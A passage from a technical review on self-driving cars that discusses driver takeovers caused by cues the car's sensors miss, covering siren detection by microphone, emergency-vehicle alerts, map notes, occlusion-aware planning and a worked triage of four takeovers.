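Zhou and colleagues treat takeovers without a visible cause as noise. Spencer and colleagues, like Korkmaz and Bıyık, assume that every decision to intervene carries information about how well the machine was driving. Ren and colleagues are somewhere in between. They accept that drivers sometimes take over late or needlessly, but remove only logs with missing sensor data or broken paths and leave the rest to the scorer.

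There is a strong case for removing takeovers unexplained by the sensor data if the aim is to train a planner. A planner can't respond to a cue it doesn't receive, and many of these takeovers reflect the driver's preferences. Keeping them adds identical scenes with opposite labels to the training set.

Removing these takeovers skews the data, though, because the uneventful drives stay in. Suppose a company has logs of 1,000 approaches to clear junctions, and in 20 of them the driver braked for no visible reason. If the company deletes those 20, every remaining log shows a car continuing safely, so continuing appears to carry no risk, even though some of the deleted takeovers may have been the only evidence that it does.

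Keeping the 20 takeovers to teach the planner some caution doesn't work well either, because neither imitation nor a takeover penalty produces a sensible amount of it. To decide how cautious a car that can't detect sirens should be at a blind junction, engineers have to weigh the risk of a collision against the delay. For that they need to know how many of the 20 drivers had heard a siren, and how often an ambulance then crossed the car's path.

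The two positions conflict much less if a company separates training from investigation. It can leave unexplained takeovers out of the planner's training set and still store them, with the driver's account, for the people who choose sensors and assess safety. Nothing in DRARL prevents this. The main drawback is the time needed to review them, and repeated takeovers at one location are a reasonable place to start. A company that only wants to improve its planner quickly has little reason to spend that time, so somebody else probably has to be responsible for the logs left out of training.

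The reported improvements are averages over many kinds of takeover, so they don't show how well a method handles those with hidden cues. If 20 of the 587 scenes in Ren and colleagues' test came from such takeovers, a method could fail all 20 and lose only 3.4 percentage points, far less than the 10.7 points it gained overall. More likely, both the old and the new system would pass most of them, because an ambulance that never appeared in the log can't collide with either car.

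The simulated studies could more easily separate takeovers whose cause the system's cameras could have shown from the rest. Liu and colleagues or Gao and colleagues could check this in the simulator's records and report the results for each group separately, but neither paper does. For takeovers by human drivers, researchers would first have to find out what the driver had noticed.

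## Supplying the missing cue or limiting the damage

No training method can recover a cue that the car never received. A company can try to supply the cue, for example by fitting microphones or adding a note to the map. Where that isn't possible, it can still record what the driver noticed and keep the planner from learning something false from the takeover.

| Cue | What could supply it | Main cost | What remains unsolved |
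|---|---|---|---|
| Siren or horn | Outside microphones, or digital alerts from emergency vehicles | New hardware, and new recordings that include sound | Wind noise, echoes, and vehicles that send no alert |
| Glance or hand signal | A perception stack that outputs head direction and gestures | Large amounts of labelled video | People who are far away, and looks that could mean several things |
| Knowledge of the street | Map notes, road-work alerts, or speeds learned place by place | Keeping the information up to date | Anything nobody has reported |
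| Hazard the driver expects | A planner that allows for road users it can't detect | Slower driving | How likely it is that someone is there |

### Microphones and siren detection

*Beginning fully autonomous operations with the 6th-generation Waymo Driver* (Waymo, 2026) describes several outside microphones around the cars' central sensor dome, placed there partly to limit wind noise. They pick up sirens and railway crossings, and the company reports that the car can often identify a siren's direction of travel before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Direction affects how the car should respond, and Waymo (2017) explained that its minivans might pull over for a siren behind them but give way at a junction for one ahead. Neither account gives a detection range in metres or an error rate.

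Teslarati reports that most privately owned Teslas, except the new Model Y, have only a cabin microphone. It also describes a planned feature that detects sirens, alerts the driver and turns down the music. The car does not save the sound data unless the owner has switched on data sharing, so a reviewer may have no recording of a siren that the car detected.

Waymo's minivans already had a system for perceiving outside sounds in 2017, although Fraunhofer IDMT's *The Hearing Car*, a German research institute's page about its own test vehicle, quotes a group leader as saying that no automated vehicle has one yet. Few developers, however, have suitable training data. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) reports that driving datasets overwhelmingly favour cameras, lidar and radar, and that learned perception systems largely lack sounds such as shouted warnings and sirens from vehicles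 out of sight. A company that fits microphones today therefore has to start recording sirens, because its old logs contain no audio.

Sirens are easier to recognise than most street sounds because their pitch rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Frequency Tracking Features for Data-Efficient Deep Siren Identification* (2024) describes an adaptive filter that tracks this changing pitch. The system in *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving* (2021), built for the Apollo self-driving platform, takes 1.5 seconds of sound from eight channels and filters out frequencies where a siren is unlikely. It then estimates whether there is a siren and, if so, its direction and distance. Sirens differ between countries, so a detector trained in one may need new recordings for another.

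Software can work out the direction from small differences in when the sound reaches each microphone. For two microphones side by side and a distant siren:

delay = d × sin θ ÷ c

Here d is the distance between the microphones, θ is the siren's angle from straight ahead, and c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. If the microphones are 1.5 metres apart and the siren is 30 degrees to the left, the sound reaches the left microphone about 2.2 milliseconds earlier.

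The car's body complicates this by blocking the direct path of sound to some of the microphones. In *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving*, Seegert, Taupitz and colleagues (2026) mounted eight microphones low on the corners of a van. They burst 80 balloons around it to determine the microphones' exact positions, and the van blocked about half of the direct paths. Then someone carried a loudspeaker past the parked van, 6 to 10 metres away. Using only the four front microphones, the system estimated the loudspeaker's direction with a median error of 1.9 degrees. A one-centimetre error in each microphone's assumed position would have raised the median error to 5.5 degrees.

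Even an error of 5.5 degrees is small enough to tell a siren ahead from one behind. The error is probably larger on the road, where a siren is usually much farther away, its sound may bounce off buildings before reaching the car, and a moving car adds wind and tyre noise.

In *AcousticBEV*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded sound in Delft from a vehicle moving at up to 50 km/h. Their system used a tenth of a second of sound from 32 roof microphones to locate ordinary moving vehicles up to about 30 metres away. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 5 degrees and 5 metres. On a measure that penalises both missed vehicles and false detections, the system scored 47.7% in scenes with at most one vehicle and 45.1% in scenes with two or three. A planner couldn't rely on this alone, though a siren should be easier to pick out than engine and tyre noise. The results are also weak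 evidence about vehicles hidden round a corner, because the researchers used lidar to establish where the vehicles were.

Cameras can help when an ambulance drives without its siren, as some do at night. *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues, 2026) describes software trained to find lit blue lights in images from four wide-angle cameras. The software found 94.1% of the lights in test images and worked at up to 70 metres in field tests. An ambulance at 60 km/h covers that distance in about four seconds, and the cameras can't detect it behind a building.

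Combining sound and video seems to work better than using either alone. In *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation*, John and Dabaja (2026) tested a system on 281 short clips showing an ambulance, a fire engine, a police car or an ordinary road. It identified 66.6% correctly with both, 56.2% with sound alone and 51.6% with video alone. A car doesn't need to tell the three kinds of emergency vehicle apart, since it should give way to all of them.

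Microphones won't solve every problem driverless cars have at emergencies. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US car-safety official described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles after one encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Most drivers would know to keep away from heavy smoke.

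### Digital alerts

An emergency vehicle can also send its position to nearby cars by radio or over the mobile network. Participants in the surveys by Weibull and colleagues wanted 15 to 20 seconds' notice. An ambulance at 60 km/h covers 250 to 330 metres in that time, so an alert would have to reach the car from several streets away, probably before a microphone could pick up the siren.

If the alert includes the emergency vehicle's planned route, it can also show whether that vehicle will cross the car's path, which the sound of a siren can't. In the original siren case, the ambulance turned off a block before the junction. A car that received the route could have continued, and a reviewer could later confirm that the driver had reason to brake and that the ambulance was not going to cross.

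Alerts only work when both vehicles have the equipment and a connection. If a fifth of a city's ambulances send no alerts, the planner must not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the road is clear. A system trained mainly on takeovers that came with an alert could easily learn to make that mistake.

Road-work crews can send similar messages about closed lanes, which let the planner slow down before the cones come into view. Errors in these messages are harder to notice, for example when a crew finishes early or moves the closure 200 metres up the road without updating the message. The planner should treat an alert as a reason for caution and use the cameras to determine which lane is open.

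### Glances and hand signals

Better cameras can capture more detail about where a pedestrian is looking than the perception stack usually passes on. Waymo's 2026 cars have 17-megapixel cameras. If such a camera's image is about 5,000 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, a pedestrian's head takes up about 34 pixels at 15 metres and 17 at 30 metres. That is probably enough to show which way the head is turned, though not where the eyes are pointing. Drivers probably rely mostly on head direction anyway.

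Deliberate signals are easier to interpret than incidental movements. A police officer's signal to stop is large and has an agreed meaning, whereas a woman who looks over her shoulder might be about to cross or might be checking for her bus. Waymo (2024) lists real-time response to first responders' hand signals among its cars' features, but gives no success rate.

To interpret a pedestrian's glance away from the car, a company has to know how often people who look away then step out. Suppose 11% of pedestrians at the kerb don't look at the car, and one in 50 of those steps into its path. The company would have to label about 45,000 pedestrians to find 100 who stepped out without looking. It can't save effort by labelling only the clips that ended in a takeover, because the system would then learn to brake for every turned head.

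### Map notes and the Porsche study

A map note can supply what the driver knows about a street, such as "children likely, 14:50 to 15:15 on school days". Once the note is among the planner's inputs, the planner can sensibly learn to slow there. The drawback is that notes need upkeep, because school hours change and a note that ignores the holidays will slow the car for an empty pavement.

A company can also let the car learn from where drivers intervene, without asking them why. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, a Porsche study published in February 2026, does this for a level 1 speed control. Because drivers tend to intervene at particular spots but not at similar ones, the researchers adjusted the system's planned speed only where the driver had intervened.

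When a driver uses the pedals, the algorithm makes the adjustment in four steps:

1. It stretches the recorded intervention backwards along the road by half its length, because people react late. The limit is the distance covered in three seconds, and the stretch is smaller near tight bends.
2. It shifts the recorded speeds so that they join the earlier driving without a jump.
3. It averages the result with the system's own planned speed, because people tend to overreact.
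4. It smooths the new speed profile and uses it on the next drive.

Suppose the system plans to pass a school at 50 km/h and the driver slows to 30 km/h for 60 metres. On the next drive, the system will aim for about 40 km/h and begin slowing up to 30 metres earlier. If she brakes to 30 km/h again, it will aim for 35 km/h on the drive after that. Changes she makes with the speed lever take effect in full, without averaging.

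Forty-three regular users of driver assistance tested the system in a simulator with a moving platform, on a 4.5 km rural road through a small village. Each person made three drives with the ordinary system, intervening freely on two of them, and then did the same with the version that learned.

| Measure | Ordinary system | Learning system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.69 | 4.27 |
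| Satisfaction with the speeds driven, out of 5 | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with an intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share of driving time using the pedals to intervene | 22.3% | 12.0% |

Forty of the 43 participants preferred the learning system's speeds. Everyone tried the ordinary system first, so practice may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. The main complaint was that the system did not explain why it was driving above or below the displayed speed. It also learned from accidental interventions, and drivers found this learning hard to undo.

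The study is good evidence that learning by place can make a car more pleasant to use. It does not show that the car learned anything about danger, since the researchers designed the test around speed preferences. A driver who slows at the same bend every day may know about a hidden driveway, may have had a fright there years ago, or may just be used to taking it slowly. All three produce the same speed profile. If she habitually drives too fast somewhere, the system can learn that too.

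Repeating the drive under different conditions can help separate knowledge from habit. If a driver slows beside a school only in term time, she is probably responding to the children. If she also slows on Sundays and in August, habit is more likely. Comparing drivers who have never met also helps. The company should make these checks before it adjusts the car's speed, because once the car slows by itself, the driver has no reason to intervene and the company gets no more evidence.

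### Planning for hidden road users

A planner can allow for hazards it can't detect by working out which areas are hidden from the sensors, assuming that someone could emerge from them, and choosing a speed at which the car could still stop.

Suppose a parked van hides the pavement, and a child running out from behind it would come into view when the car was 10 metres away. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s², it needs about 13 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but just under 10 metres from 33 km/h. The planner should therefore slow the car to about 33 km/h, as a careful driver might, even though the sensors can't detect whether a child is there.

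A car that assumes a child is about to run out from behind every parked vehicle will be slow and will annoy the traffic behind it, so the planner needs to estimate how likely a child is to be on a given street at a given hour. Sound might eventually help, as Fraunhofer IDMT suggests that a car could hear children playing before its cameras detect them. But Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), who collected 1,321 hours of roadside recordings, describe detecting pedestrians by sound as challenging in *Audio-Based Pedestrian Detection in the Presence of Vehicular Noise*.

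The Munich test car had a module for hidden pedestrians and another for junctions, but Seegert and colleagues switched off the junction module because it could not handle the situations in their study. They note that researchers have published suitable algorithms, but open-source driving software still needs versions that work on real roads and cover all road users. Even a good version would not replace a microphone, because it could not tell whether a blind junction hid an ambulance.

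### When the company can't supply the cue

The easiest fallback is a short note from the driver, stored with the log. Seegert and colleagues recommend such notes, along with debriefs and audio. Before watching the video, the driver should say what she noticed and what she expected to happen. A note such as "Siren from the left, getting louder, thought it would cross" takes about five seconds to say and can save a reviewer an hour.

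A company can check the note against cabin audio. A microphone near the driver's head records roughly what she could have heard with the windows closed and the fan on, which an outside microphone can't do. It also picks up private conversations. The company can limit this by continuously overwriting the recording and saving only the 30 seconds before a takeover, with everyone's consent.

If the note and the audio don't show why the driver took over, the reviewer can label the cause "unknown". The planner's training set should then exclude the takeover and the window before it, so that the window counts as neither good nor bad driving. DRARL also discards such cases from training, but here the log stays in a review queue, and someone reopens it when a similar takeover occurs at the same place or new evidence arrives.

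Reviewers should investigate a random sample of the queued cases as well as repeated takeovers at one location, because only a random sample shows how common hidden cues are. If 12 of 60 randomly chosen cases involve a hidden cue, the share among all queued cases is probably between 12% and 32%.

Finally, a company can build test scenes that contain the cue. These work best in pairs that show the same green light and empty junction, with a siren and a crossing ambulance in only one of the two. A car without a microphone will approach both junctions the same way until the ambulance appears, so it will either brake needlessly in one or start braking too late in the other. The number of pairs also matters, because a system that passes all 60 of its siren scenes could still fail in about 5% of similar ones.

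### Triage of four takeovers

Suppose four takeovers occur in one week on a test car that stores driver notes and cabin audio but has no outside microphones. For each one, the reviewer checks the driver's account and then asks whether the planner received the cue.

| Takeover | Did the planner receive the cue? | Use in planner training | Who deals with it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siren | No, no outside sensor registers it | Leave out | The people who choose sensors and assess safety |
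| Glance | No, the perception stack drops it | Leave out until the planner receives head direction | The perception team |
| School gate | No, it is in the driver's memory | Leave out until the map includes the school's hours | The map team |
| Plain distrust | There is no hidden cue, and the planner had detected the van | Keep, with the automation's driving labelled acceptable | The people who train the safety drivers |

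In the siren case, the cabin audio has a siren growing louder for three seconds before the driver brakes, and the ambulance service confirms that a vehicle was nearby. The reviewer records the cause as "siren, not registered by the car" and asks for a pair of test scenes. Fitting microphones later won't make this log suitable for training, because the log still won't contain the outside sound. Without the cabin audio or an ambulance service record, the reviewer would have labeled the cause "unknown".

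The driver in the second case noted that a woman at the kerb was looking the other way. The stored video shows her turning her head away about a second before the driver braked, but the perception stack reported only a standing pedestrian. The perception team adds the clip to its labelled examples, together with clips of people who looked away and stayed where they were. If the video had shown her facing the car throughout, the reviewer would have doubted the driver's note and looked for another cause, such as a step forward.

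At the school gate, the driver braked at 14:58 although the pavement was empty. She noted that the school lets out at three, which the timetable confirmed. The reviewer found that other drivers had slowed there on 9 of 11 afternoon trips in term time, but on only 1 of 40 trips at other times. That was enough to justify a map note with hours and term dates. If she had been the only driver to slow down, the reviewer would have kept the case in the queue, since her braking could have been habit.

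The fourth driver braked behind a parked van and says only that she didn't trust the car to stop. According to the log, the car had tracked the van continuously from 60 metres away and was already planning to brake. In a replay, the car stops in good time, so the reviewer can label the automation's driving acceptable. If the driver keeps doing this, showing her what the car has detected will probably help more than retraining the planner. If several drivers do it, the reviewer should check earlier logs for vans that the car failed to detect.
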